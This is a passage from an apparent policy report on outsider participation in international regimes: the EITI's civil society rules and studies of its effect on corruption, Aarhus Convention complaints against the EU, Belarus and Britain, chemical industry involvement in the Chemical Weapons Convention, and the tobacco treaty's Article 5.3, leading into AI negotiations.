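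When assessors judge whether civil society is free, they consider other organizations that speak publicly about natural resources as well as the members of the national group. Friendly members therefore cannot vouch for a government that is closing down everyone else. Azerbaijan used many pro-government organizations to lobby for its position, according to Turan's *EITI board meeting has no consensus on Azerbaijan*. These organizations told the EITI that the authorities had simplified grant registration, lifted travel bans and released bank accounts. Other groups disputed this, and the board suspended Azerbaijan despite the lobbying.

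Smaller disputes are harder to judge from outside. Guyana installed a new national group in August 2025, and major civil society organizations immediately challenged how its members had been chosen. Kaieteur News (2026), a Guyanese newspaper, reports that a mediator stepped in and the process produced five new civil society members in November. Policy Forum Guyana and the Guyana Human Rights Association boycotted the process, and civil society still lacked its full membership at the end of the year. A boycott denies the group credibility but also lets anyone willing to take part fill the seats.

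Validation can catch such problems only when an assessment takes place. In 2025 the board lengthened the interval between assessments, so a government can keep a hand-picked group for longer before assessors return. The board also added a mid-term check on whether countries have made the corrections it asked for.

### What improved and what did not

Disclosure improved. By 2025 the EITI had published open data on $3.3 trillion of government revenue, covering 780 fiscal years across its members. Between 2006 and 2013, governments published more data as soon as they joined, but perceptions of corruption in their countries did not change.

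It is harder to tell whether the scheme reduced corruption, because poor countries and those with a reputation for corruption are more likely to join. One early study found more corruption in member countries than elsewhere, but this mostly reflects which countries had joined. In *The Transparency Paradox*, David-Barrett and Okamura (2013) asked why such governments would volunteer for scrutiny. These governments probably join because membership helps them attract aid and investment.

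Sovacool, Walter and colleagues (2016) used the World Bank's governance indicators to compare the first 16 EITI members, before and after joining, with non-members. Control of corruption, political stability and the rule of law improved at similar rates in both groups, and most measures of economic development also differed little. The researchers attributed this to the EITI's narrow mandate, which did not cover how governments spent the money. Fenton Villar objects that the study counted countries that had joined only recently as members, which could hide an effect that takes years to appear.

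Papyrakis, Rieger and Gilberthorpe (2017), in *Corruption and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative*, reached a more favourable result with data from 2002 to 2011. They asked whether membership weakens the tendency of corruption to worsen in countries that depend on minerals:

yearly change in score = a × mineral share + b × (mineral share × EITI commitment) + controls + country term + error

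The score is Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which then ran from 0 to 10, with higher scores for countries perceived as less corrupt. The mineral share is mineral income as a share of the economy. In the simplest version, a was −0.147 and b was 0.160, so a commitment to join fully offset the decline. With controls for income and growth, the commitment offset about three quarters of the decline.

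The paper describes −0.147 as the yearly effect of one extra percentage point of mineral income. That can't be right, because a country that gets 20 percent of its income from minerals would then lose almost three points a year on a ten-point scale. The coefficient probably describes a hypothetical economy that gets all its income from minerals. On that reading, a country at 20 percent would lose about 0.03 points a year outside the EITI, or 0.4 points in 15 years. Membership would prevent that loss, which is a modest benefit. The method also relies partly on differences between countries, so governments that were already reforming when they joined could produce the same pattern.

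Fenton Villar tried to deal with this by weighting the non-members so that, as a group, they resembled the members at the start. The study then compared changes in a corruption index that combines 110 questions from 17 surveys and is easier to compare over time than the usual indices. Scores improved significantly more among members, and the evidence was strongest for those that fully met the EITI's standard. But the weights do not account for a government's determination to fight corruption, which would help a country both meet the standard and become less corrupt.

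Studies of single countries have also had mixed results. Researchers compared individual members with a weighted average of other countries and found that corruption scores improved in Zambia and slightly in Trinidad and Tobago, but not in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras or Peru.

All these studies measure perceived corruption. Business people and analysts who know that a country has joined the EITI, or passed its assessment, may give it a better rating for that reason alone. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a gain in legitimacy without any change in how officials behave.

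None of the studies isolates the effect of civil society. Fenton Villar's result for fully compliant countries comes closest, but compliance also depended on audits, deadlines and the quality of the data. Validation assesses civil society engagement separately from disclosure, so researchers could compare members that publish equally good data but differ in how freely campaigners take part. Until someone does, it will be unclear whether publishing the accounts would achieve as much without the national groups.

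An independent evaluation in 2022 used opinion surveys and country case studies. According to EITI's *Report from the Secretariat* (2022), the EITI was widely regarded as effective in the countries that implement it, but that is mainly evidence of legitimacy. The evaluators found that people involved disagreed about how the scheme was supposed to bring about change. In their case study of the United Kingdom, they asked whether a country with very high transparency was struggling to make the scheme relevant. Two of their four main recommendations, listed in UK EITI's *Independent evaluation of EITI published*, were to reinvest in the three-sided model and to measure "what matters".

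### Departures and suspensions in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Chile joined, and the board removed Honduras because the Honduran government had largely stopped taking part and the national group no longer functioned. The board assessed twelve countries that year. It told Tajikistan, which scored 55 out of 100, to act quickly so that civil society could take part fully, and it called on Niger to restore the conditions for people to participate freely. It has also placed Tanzania and Madagascar under enhanced scrutiny.

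Burkina Faso left the EITI in December 2026 after 17 years. The EITI's board had given it a moderate score of 75.5 points in 2023, while noting that the country had been through two coups the year before. This year the military government dissolved all political parties. Its finance minister, Aboubakar Nacanabo, accused the EITI of drifting from its mission since 2023 and of making unfounded allegations, including about restrictions on civil society and Western broadcasters. Azerbaijan had made a similar argument nine years earlier.

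Like Azerbaijan, Burkina Faso was financially able to leave. It mined 94 tonnes of gold in 2025, and CRIDEM's *Le Burkina Faso va quitter l'Initiative pour la transparence*, which reproduces a report by the French broadcaster RFI, puts mining at 15 to 20 percent of public revenue. The national EITI process had also produced awkward findings. One study done through it estimated $4.93 billion in illicit financial flows linked to five minerals between 2012 and 2021, with gold accounting for 61 percent.

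Burkina Faso's government has created its own secretariat to trace mining income and check that companies pay their taxes. GHANA MMA's *Burkina Faso quits global mining transparency body* (2026) reports that the secretariat will answer to the president and the prime minister, and that the cabinet paper did not specify whether companies or civic groups would have a place on it.

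## Public complaints under the Aarhus Convention on environmental rights

Unions that complain to the ILO also vote on its treaties and have colleagues on the committee that hears the complaint, so it is hard to tell how much the right to complain achieves by itself. The Aarhus Convention is a better test, because only its parties (states and the European Union) can vote, but any member of the public can complain.

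Governments adopted the convention in the Danish city of Aarhus in 1998, under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It gives people the right to get environmental information that public authorities hold, to take part in decisions such as permits for power plants, and to go to court if an authority breaks environmental law or denies them either of the other two rights. It has 48 parties, mostly in Europe and Central Asia (Langrand 2025, *Near rebellions and underhand tactics at Aarhus Convention*). The EU and all its member states are parties.

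### How a complaint works

The treaty allows for a complaint procedure, which the parties created at their first meeting, in Lucca, Italy, in 2002. UNECE's *Decision I/7 Review of Compliance* (2004) set up a Compliance Committee of eight people, since raised to nine, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Environmental groups and governments can both nominate candidates, but only the parties elect them.

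A complaint goes through four steps:

1. One or more members of the public write to the secretariat, with evidence that a party is breaking the convention.
2. The Committee decides whether to take the case. It refuses complaints that are anonymous, abusive or manifestly unreasonable, and it considers whether the complainant could have obtained a remedy at home.
3. The government has up to five months to reply. The Committee can hold a hearing, but it needs the government's consent to gather information in the country.
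4. The Committee publishes findings and recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, which takes place every four years, decides whether to endorse them. It can also declare the party in breach, caution it or suspend its "rights and privileges".

Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Committee's findings. The legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg write that findings do not bind directly, but that once the parties endorse them they help to settle what the convention means. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026), a collection of the findings, goes further and wrongly calls the legally binding character of endorsed findings "undisputed".

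### The case against the European Union

In 2008 ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, complained that the EU denied the public access to its courts. People can normally challenge an EU measure addressed to somebody else only if it concerns them individually. Since 1963 the EU's Court of Justice has read this to mean that the measure must affect them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. A decision to allow a pesticide may affect millions of people in the same way, and on this reading none of them can challenge it.

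The EU had a partial substitute in its 2006 Aarhus Regulation, which let environmental groups ask an EU institution to review its own decision and go to court over the reply. But the procedure covered only decisions about individual cases, not general rules. The convention requires more, because members of the public must be able to challenge acts by public authorities that break environmental law, as UK Human Rights Blog's *The biter bit* (2017) explains.

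In 2011 the Committee warned that the EU would be in breach of the convention if its court kept to this reading and the EU offered no adequate alternative. ClientEarth reported that both were still the case in 2016, when the Committee issued draft findings. In its final findings, on 17 March 2017, the Committee held that the EU was breaking the convention.

On 29 June 2017 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the EU vote against the findings, objecting that they did not recognize the EU's special legal order. The EU had supported every earlier finding, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment. National ministers rejected the proposal, according to Greens/EFA's *Commission’s embarrassing reaction on access to justice on environmental matters*, and the EU took a compromise position. When the parties met in Montenegro that September, they postponed the decision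 for four years. No party had obtained a postponement before, according to *EU and Belarus politics overshadow Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* by Bechtel (2021), a lawyer at ClientEarth.

The EU changed its rules anyway. The Commission published a study of the problem in 2019, and the EU amended the Aarhus Regulation in October 2021, shortly before the next meeting of the parties. Environmental groups can now request a review of general rules as well as individual decisions. Since 2023 individuals can do so too, if they show that the measure harms their rights in particular or collect 4,000 supporters from at least five member states.

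The evidence that the complaint caused this change is unusually direct. The European Commission described its *Report on European Union implementation of the Aarhus Convention* (2019) as part of the response to the Committee's criticism. The reform still took 13 years, and ClientEarth had lawyers who could pursue the case for that long, as well as allies among national ministers and in the European Parliament.

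The EU delayed a second case in much the same way. In March 2021 the Committee found that the public could not properly challenge the Commission's decisions on state aid (government subsidies to businesses). Parliament agreed to correct this in the 2021 amendment, but the member states did not. The EU obtained another postponement, over strong criticism from Norway and Switzerland. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports that the EU reformed the state aid rules in 2025, ten years after the complaint.

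The new review procedure also has limits. Ziegler (2026), in *EU's Aarhus Regulation cannot be used to challenge indirectly a level of climate ambition*, describes a case in which two civil society groups asked the Commission to review how much greenhouse gas it allows each country to emit. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal because the Commission was only carrying out targets that the legislature had set. This probably does not breach the convention, because the Committee had held, in the first part of its findings on ClientEarth's complaint, that the right to a review does not cover bodies acting as legislators.

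### How many complaints succeed

By 17 October 2024, the Compliance Committee had received 210 complaints from the public and only three submissions from parties, according to Clement's *Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, a presentation for European environmental judges. If the procedure had relied on governments to report each other, it would have had almost no cases.

The number of complaints that led to a finding of breach is less certain. Schneider and Andrusevych summarize nearly 100 cases, all but two of them from the public. They chose cases for their legal interest and left out findings that repeated earlier reasoning, so their list cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The Committee does not always side with complainants. *Non-Judicial, Advisory, Yet Impactful?* (2020) counts 13 cases in which it rejected an alleged breach of the article on access to courts.

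The same study offers the best estimate of how often parties follow the Committee's findings. It compared the Committee's rulings on access to courts from 2004 to 2012, which concerned 12 parties, with the progress reviews that later Meetings of the Parties adopted. Parties had made at least some progress in fewer than 41 percent of cases and none in 59 percent. The study concluded that compliance depends more on whether a ruling suits a party's domestic circumstances than on the Committee's design or the legal status of its rulings.

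These percentages cover only access to courts, which is probably the hardest of the convention's three rights to change because doing so often requires new legislation. The study also predates the EU's 2021 amendment. But "some progress" is a low standard, and it may refer only to compliance on paper. When Germany changed its law after a finding, the Committee accepted the new text without asking for evidence of how German courts applied it.

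People close to the Committee rate it more highly. Ebbesson (2025), its former chair, argues in *Ten years a chair* that it has promoted compliance but has too many cases and too little money to review them in good time. In *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties*, Bechtel (2025), a lawyer for a frequent complainant, calls it arguably the most effective mechanism of its kind. That may be true, since most environmental treaties do not let the public complain, but neither Ebbesson nor Bechtel is a neutral judge.

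A party can acknowledge a breach for years without ending it, as Britain has done. The Committee criticized the cost of bringing environmental cases there, including nuisance claims over problems such as noise or smell. The parties recorded in 2017 and 2021 that Britain had not corrected this, and the matter was still open in February 2026, according to the barristers' chambers No5 (2026).

### Belarus

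The Committee had been examining Belarus's treatment of environmental activists since 2014. Ecohome, founded in 1996, was one of the groups that complained. In July 2021 the justice ministry demanded proof of its address and a list of its members. Ecohome sent more than 1,000 pages, the ministry called them insufficient, and on 31 August the Supreme Court dissolved the group. The Committee found that this punished people for using their rights, which the convention forbids.

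The parties took up the case in October 2021. Belarus accepted no compromise in three days of negotiation, so the parties held the convention's first vote on a matter of substance. They voted 37 to 4, with one abstention, to suspend Belarus's rights and privileges from February 2022 unless it reinstated Ecohome. Under a consensus rule like the Kimberley Process's, Belarus could have blocked the decision alone.

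The sanction was mild. Belarus could no longer chair the convention's bodies but kept its vote, according to DeSmog's *Belarus Chastised for Persecuting Environmental Defenders* (2021). Belarus did not reinstate Ecohome. Soyuz.by's *Belarus to withdraw from Aarhus Convention* reported that President Lukashenko ordered the country's withdrawal in July 2022 and that the government complained of a "biased and discriminatory attitude". The withdrawal took effect on 24 October 2022, according to the United Nations' *Belarus* (2022). Belarusians then lost the right to complain under the convention about anything their government did afterwards. Belarus did not leave the ILO, which adopted measures against it in 2023.

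The parties treated the EU very differently when it resisted, and voting power is a likely reason. EU member states make up more than half of the parties and take a common position, so the other parties could hardly have outvoted them.

### Protection for people who complain

Someone who fears punishment can ask the Committee to keep their identity secret, and the Committee must then withhold it from every government. The Kimberley Process had no such rule for informants like Farai Maguwu, whom Zimbabwe jailed. But secrecy cannot protect a group like Ecohome, whose work is public.

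Partly for this reason, the parties created a second procedure in 2021: a special rapporteur who responds quickly when someone faces persecution or harassment for using their rights under the convention. In June 2022 they elected Michel Forst, who had held a similar UN post for human rights defenders. Anyone can write to Forst without a lawyer and without first going to court in their own country. He can write to the government, make the case public or issue a protection measure that requires the government to end the harassment.

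Forst told Coiley (2026), in *Who Protects Environmental Defenders?*, that his post had received more than 115 complaints from 23 countries since 2022. That is strong evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how often his letters to governments help. Forst also publishes how often governments reply, which is easy to count. Whether the letters help is harder to judge, because a government that has stopped harassing someone may have done so because it silenced them.

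### The 2025 meeting

The parties last met in Geneva in November 2025, with more than 300 participants, including about 47 campaign groups and other organizations. The main dispute was over a complaint Friends of the Earth made in October 2017 about Britain's law on leaving the EU. The Committee took eight years to decide it. Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that the findings, adopted a month before the meeting, criticized Britain for not routinely consulting the public on draft environmental legislation.

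Britain refused to endorse the findings, saying they would cause "constitutional upheaval". The EU supported delaying recent findings in general, arguing that governments had not had time to assess them. The Committee's chair, Áine Ryall, replied that it had met every deadline and said, "We have played by your rules." Barritt and Leino-Sandberg point out that the previous six meetings had followed the same timetable. The parties postponed only the decision on Britain.

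The EU also nominated an official from the Commission's legal service to the Committee, although by custom members do not work for a government. Ryall threatened to resign, and Norway, Switzerland and campaign groups objected. The Commission then accepted a compromise candidate. The parties re-elected Forst by 41 votes to 1 in a ballot that Azerbaijan had requested, according to the Council of the EU's *Eighth session of the Meeting of the Parties to the Aarhus Convention* (2025).

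Lack of money may be a bigger threat to the convention than any of these disputes. It had only about $20,000 available for 2026, and the secretariat warned that it might have to stop supporting parts of the work, beginning with the rapid response procedure. The parties nevertheless accepted an EU proposal to keep contributions voluntary. When they discussed funding again in June 2026, most still did not offer what was needed, according to Martins's *Aarhus Convention* (2026).

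The parties are also reviewing the complaint procedure. The Council of the EU's *Thirtieth meeting of the Working Group of the Parties* (2026) records that the EU supports an independent Committee but is open to revisiting the 2002 decision that created it. The right to complain comes from that decision rather than the treaty's text, so the parties could narrow the right without amending the treaty.

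### How much depends on Europe

The EU case shows that a right to complain can change a law even when complainants have no vote and none of their colleagues sit on the committee, but the right may not work as well elsewhere. ClientEarth could publish its criticism freely, lobby ministers and elected members of parliament, and expect the EU to follow its own amended rules, whereas Ecohome, which used the same procedure, lost its legal existence.

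Courts and a free press make it safer to complain and give governments a reason to care about the outcome, but Britain's record on legal costs shows that they are not enough either. The Committee has also heard cases against Kazakhstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan. Comparing how those governments and western European ones responded would help to show how much the domestic setting matters.

The subject of the complaints also helps, because people know when an authority has denied them a document or a judge has refused to hear their case, and they can report the breach themselves.

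A complaint about AI infrastructure will test how well the procedure works when officials withhold information. European officials hold figures on the environmental impact of AI data centres but will not publish them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). The investigative newsroom filed the complaint with the Committee in September 2026. Martins reports that authorities usually cite security or competition to justify such refusals. Governments and AI companies would probably give the same reasons for withholding safety information. If this complaint takes as long as the one about Britain, the Committee will decide it in 2034.

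## Companies in the chemical weapons and tobacco treaties

Concern about trade secrets once stood in the way of a ban on chemical weapons. Inspectors had to enter ordinary chemical plants to check such a ban, and companies feared that their manufacturing methods would reach competitors. Governments responded by letting the companies help work out the inspection rules. A decade later, the governments that wrote the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty instead promised to protect their policies from the industry. Only states negotiated and voted on the two treaties, whereas employers have votes in the ILO.

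### Chemical companies and the inspection rules

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in some inks, and one reaction turns it into mustard gas. A government could therefore make weapons in a commercial factory, and inspectors who visited only military sites would miss them.

States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 1984 the United States proposed mandatory "challenge" inspections, which one state could demand at a site in another. *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by National Authority CWC, the Indian agency that implements the treaty, dates the chemical industry's active part in the talks from 1986.

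In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical weapons in war. They came to favour a ban after the public turned against them over Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, and the gas leak that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. By 1990 Occidental Chemical was refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas. The industry's reputation affected all of its business, of which weapons were only a small part.

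In September 1989 Australia hosted companies and officials from at least 65 governments in Canberra. Representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers pledged support for a treaty banning chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. Until then the major producers had disagreed about inspections. Delegates from poorer countries, who worried that a ban would hold back their economies, were the last to accept the statement. Australia's foreign minister then sent a small team to Geneva to work on the treaty's text. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* credits the team's scientific adviser with drafting the technical annexes and extending inspections to more of the industry. The companies' involvement therefore did not obviously narrow the inspections.

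In the same period, governments held trial inspections at working plants to test the draft procedures, which helped them judge how much an inspector needs to see. To check whether a reactor is making nerve agent, inspectors have to test for the agent and compare the plant's records with its declaration, but they rarely need the recipe for the plant's legitimate product. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1993 that some trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing for visits.

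The Chemical Weapons Convention gives companies considerable protection for confidential information. During a challenge inspection, a plant may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and ask inspectors to test samples only for listed chemicals. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the annex on confidentiality has the same legal force as the articles. Inspectors must keep secrets for five years after they leave the job, and a commission settles disputes over leaks.

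Some American businesses still opposed the treaty. At a 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the committee's chair warned of unconstitutional searches and industrial espionage, and a business group testified alongside other critics. The main trade association supported the treaty. Its 193 members held more than 90 percent of US capacity for basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, which reproduces campaign material from the time. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined, so these companies would have lost customers if the US had stayed out.

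The Senate approved the treaty but barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, and a later law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These exceptions came from the domestic politics of ratification, not from the talks with industry in Geneva.

### Inspections and alleged breaches

The convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Under the supervision of its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), governments destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline. Japan is still clearing weapons that its army abandoned in China, and had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive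 Council* (2026).

The companies' help with the rules mattered more for industrial inspections. A company reports its work with listed chemicals to a national authority, which in Britain is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The government sends a declaration to the OPCW, which selects sites to inspect and usually gives two to five days' notice. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match the declaration and look for signs of banned chemicals.

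| Type of site | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents such as sarin, which have hardly any civilian use | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapons ingredients with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Many other organic chemicals, above set quantities | 130 |

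These 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW used to carry out 241 a year, according to Diplomat Magazine. It plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general warned in March 2026 that travel costs and worsening security might make the 2026 plan impossible.

The protection of trade secrets seems to have worked. *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, an early report from the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), describes every inspection there as smooth. In 2008 ICCA, the world association of chemical companies, judged that the treaty had balanced verification with the industry's legitimate interests. Although both organizations had helped create the arrangement, the companies would have had good reason to complain about a serious leak.

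The worst alleged breaches have involved armies and security services, not chemical companies. Syria joined the convention in 2013, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. In January 2026 OPCW investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people. The government that replaced the Assad regime lets inspectors search for what its predecessor hid, but 19 of the 26 problems the OPCW has identified in Syria's declarations remain unresolved. The old programme may have used more than 100 sites.

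Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of chemical attacks. The OPCW has confirmed that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans as a method of warfare. In July 2025 Dutch military intelligence reported that Russian troops were also using chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces, according to IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025). In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine.

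The OPCW can do little about such cases unless its members act. In 2018 they voted to let it identify who was responsible for attacks in Syria, but it has no standing power to do so elsewhere. The director-general said the OPCW could not investigate allegations in Sudan's civil war on its own initiative. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

Better cooperation from companies would probably not have prevented these attacks. Chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped in cylinders, is not on the treaty's lists because industry uses huge quantities of it, for example to purify water. Using it as a weapon is still illegal, but routine inspections do not track it.

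Civil society organizations have less contact with the OPCW than the chemical industry does, although neither has a vote. ICCA describes the OPCW's contact with chemical industry associations as a structured dialogue. Campaigners and academics may attend the annual conference, but states approve the list of groups, and one state's objection can exclude a group. The Executive Council, which deals with suspected breaches between conferences, meets without them. They have no right to file complaints and, unlike campaigners in the Kimberley Process, cannot join inspections.

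According to IDSA's *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, some groups became "service providers" after 1997, publishing analyses of the treaty and preparing briefing books for its conferences. Outsiders also supply evidence, as when Syrian rescue workers gave samples and testimony to OPCW investigators. But the secrecy that reassures companies makes it harder for outsiders to check the OPCW. Participants were already discussing this conflict at Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998).

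### Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention

The 2003 WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control commits its 183 parties to measures such as tobacco taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free public places. US lawsuits had forced cigarette companies to release internal documents showing how they had worked for decades to weaken and delay such measures. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* traces Article 5.3 of the convention to these revelations. The article obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". According to Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, no other international public health treaty explicitly tries to manage the risks from a particular industry.

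*Norms, rules and policy tools* records that the parties unanimously adopted guidelines on the article in 2008. The guidelines start from the premise that the industry's interests and those of public health are irreconcilable. If a cigarette company offers a school system a free programme to discourage teenagers from smoking, the guidelines advise officials to refuse, because such programmes improve the company's image and give its staff access to government. The tax office may discuss a new tax stamp with the same company, but only as far as regulation requires, and it should publish a record. The guidelines also advise governments to turn down draft laws from the industry and keep its employees off their delegations to the treaty's conferences.

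The guidelines limit contact without ending it. *Who calls the shots in tobacco control policy?*, a study of six European countries, reports that Finland and Ireland let companies respond to public consultations but do not negotiate with them afterwards. A few interviewees said that the industry sometimes made useful suggestions, for example about how to implement a policy.

### How many governments apply it

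Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 155 parties against 24 of the guidelines' recommendations. The average party had acted on about four of them (16 percent), and only eight parties had acted on more than half. Most of these measures were older laws on matters such as officials' conflicts of interest and party funding. Measures adopted in response to the treaty usually covered only the health ministry and rarely mentioned groups acting on the industry's behalf. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because governments' reports were poor and the researchers received only 15 replies from the 104 governments they emailed.

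More recent figures are mixed. Of the 129 parties that reported to the treaty's secretariat in 2025, 44 percent said they had measures to limit unnecessary contact with the industry, but only a quarter mentioned significant progress on Article 5.3 (WHO FCTC, 2025). *Implementing the World Health Organization* (Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an index in which civil society groups score countries from 0 to 100 for industry interference. Between 2023 and 2025, scores worsened in 46 of 90 countries and improved in 34.

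Some governments profit from the companies they are supposed to keep at a distance. *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* found senior officials on the board of British American Tobacco's subsidiary in Bangladesh. India has no national policy on Article 5.3, but many of its states do. Bhojani and colleagues studied 17 of them and found that fewer than half had a working committee to oversee the policy. Officials and campaigners in these states still thought that visible interference had declined, and some agencies had turned down the industry's money.

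### Whether it leads to stronger policies

In *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the interference index for 30 countries with a later score for their tobacco policies. The policy score runs from 6 to 29 and covers measures such as smoke-free places, health warnings and advertising bans. Each extra point of interference was associated with a policy score 0.088 points lower. The Dominican Republic scored 96 for interference and Brunei 15, which corresponds to a difference of about seven points in the policy score. An analysis of 72 countries gave almost the same estimate.

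One part of the index comes closer to testing Article 5.3 because it records preventive steps from the guidelines, such as procedures for disclosing meetings with the industry. Countries that had taken fewer of these steps had weaker policies. But this was the only one of the index's seven parts with a statistically significant link to the overall policy score. If the seven tests were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about one time in five.

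Lee and colleagues also found no significant link between industry interference and tobacco taxes, which the WHO considers the most effective measure. This might be because finance ministries usually set taxes, while the new safeguards under Article 5.3 mostly cover health ministries. Low interference does not guarantee a large drop in tobacco use. In Brunei, where interference is low, the share of people who use tobacco fell only from 16.7 percent in 2000 to 16.2 percent in 2020.

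Strong tobacco policies could also lead governments to apply Article 5.3 strictly, rather than the reverse. In the six-country European study, governments tended to interpret the article strictly where health groups already dominated tobacco policy, and mostly treated it as a rule about transparency where the industry dominated. Strict application and strong laws may therefore both come from a government's determination to reduce smoking. Britain, which has advanced tobacco policies and applies the article more fully than most, fits either explanation.

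### Ways around the exclusion

Tobacco companies can still influence the treaty's conferences through governments. Before the November 2025 conference in Geneva, the Honduran foreign ministry met with British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and a Philip Morris subsidiary to coordinate the country's position. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, a record kept by researchers at the University of Bath, describes this meeting and dozens of other approaches.

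Parties have agreed to confirm that they considered the guidelines when choosing their delegates, according to Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021). Each government gives this assurance about itself. When the parties debated a declaration of interests in 2018, the draft made it voluntary for everyone except non-governmental organizations, which have no vote, according to Devex's *At anti-tobacco conference, a race to beat industry tactics*.

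The industry also works through allied groups. The World Vapers' Alliance campaigns on behalf of consumers but receives money from a group that has taken tobacco funding. The International Tobacco Growers' Association speaks for farmers, although cigarette manufacturers set it up. Brazilian politicians and industry representatives travelled to Geneva together, failed to get into the sessions and met Brazil's ambassador instead. An American group with industry links held a rival event called "Good COP 2.0" in a Geneva hotel.

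The official conference agreed on non-binding decisions about environmental damage and the industry's legal liability. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, reports that a proposed ban on plastic cigarette filters failed. Delegates also could not agree on e-cigarettes and other new products. Brazil wanted to encourage further measures against nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a text closer to the industry's view. The parties postponed the question to their 2027 conference in Armenia. Gan Quan of the public health organization Vital Strategies called the composition of the delegations "a bit out of control".

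It is hard to tell how much of this deadlock the industry caused, because some governments have their own reasons to resist, such as protecting farmers' jobs or a belief that e-cigarettes help people stop smoking. The conference tries to decide by consensus, so the industry may be able to stall a proposal by persuading only a few governments.

Critics say the exclusion also keeps out consumers and useful evidence. GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC* (2025) argues that the treaty's hostility to safer nicotine products is holding back public health. The paper's publisher receives grants from a foundation that Philip Morris International funds, but that does not make the argument wrong, and Britain's health service recommends e-cigarettes to smokers who want to quit. An Asian consumer coalition that denies any industry ties complains that governments use Article 5.3 to shut out independent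 groups. Checking who funds a group would be fairer than judging it by its opinion of e-cigarettes, and would be harder for front groups to evade.

### When an industry's interests fit a treaty's aim

Chemical companies could obey the weapons ban and still prosper, because almost everything they sold remained legal. The treaty also bound their competitors and helped to repair their reputation. The tobacco convention aims to reduce tobacco sales, so cigarette companies would lose if it succeeded. A useful test is therefore whether an industry could stay profitable if every state complied with the treaty. The diamond industry partly passes this test because honest dealers benefited from removing conflict diamonds from the market, but it still wanted the cheapest and least intrusive controls.

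The industries also differed in how much governments needed their knowledge. Inspectors had to learn how a chemical plant works and how to check it without exposing its secrets, and the people who ran the plants knew most about both. Regulators need information from tobacco companies too, but they can demand it by law, and almost two thirds of the parties that reported in 2025 require companies to disclose what their products emit. It is easier to force a company to hand over data than to help design a good inspection. AI developers would not clearly match either industry, because they have knowledge that inspectors would need but could lose sales under strict limits.

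An industry's position can also change from one treaty to the next. The American drug industry's trade association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention but objected to routine inspections under a planned addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The United States rejected that plan in 2001, citing risks to its defence research and companies' secrets.

Neither treaty shows what would have happened under the other's approach. No group of states has set up international inspections of chemical plants without consulting the industry, or written a tobacco treaty with cigarette companies as advisers. The chemical companies' help may have made inspections workable, but governments may have consulted them because they already expected cooperation. The end of the Cold War also made a chemical weapons ban much easier to agree, whatever the companies did. Smoking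 was already falling in many rich countries before the tobacco convention. The chemical weapons treaty also required companies to give up very little, so their good record under it is subject to the warning from Downs and colleagues about undemanding treaties.

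## Who has taken part in international AI negotiations since 2023

Since 2023, unions and employers have voted on international rules for AI only at the International Labour Organization (ILO), and those rules cover only work through digital platforms. In the other main processes, governments alone decided what to agree, and outsiders could at most attend, speak and send in comments.

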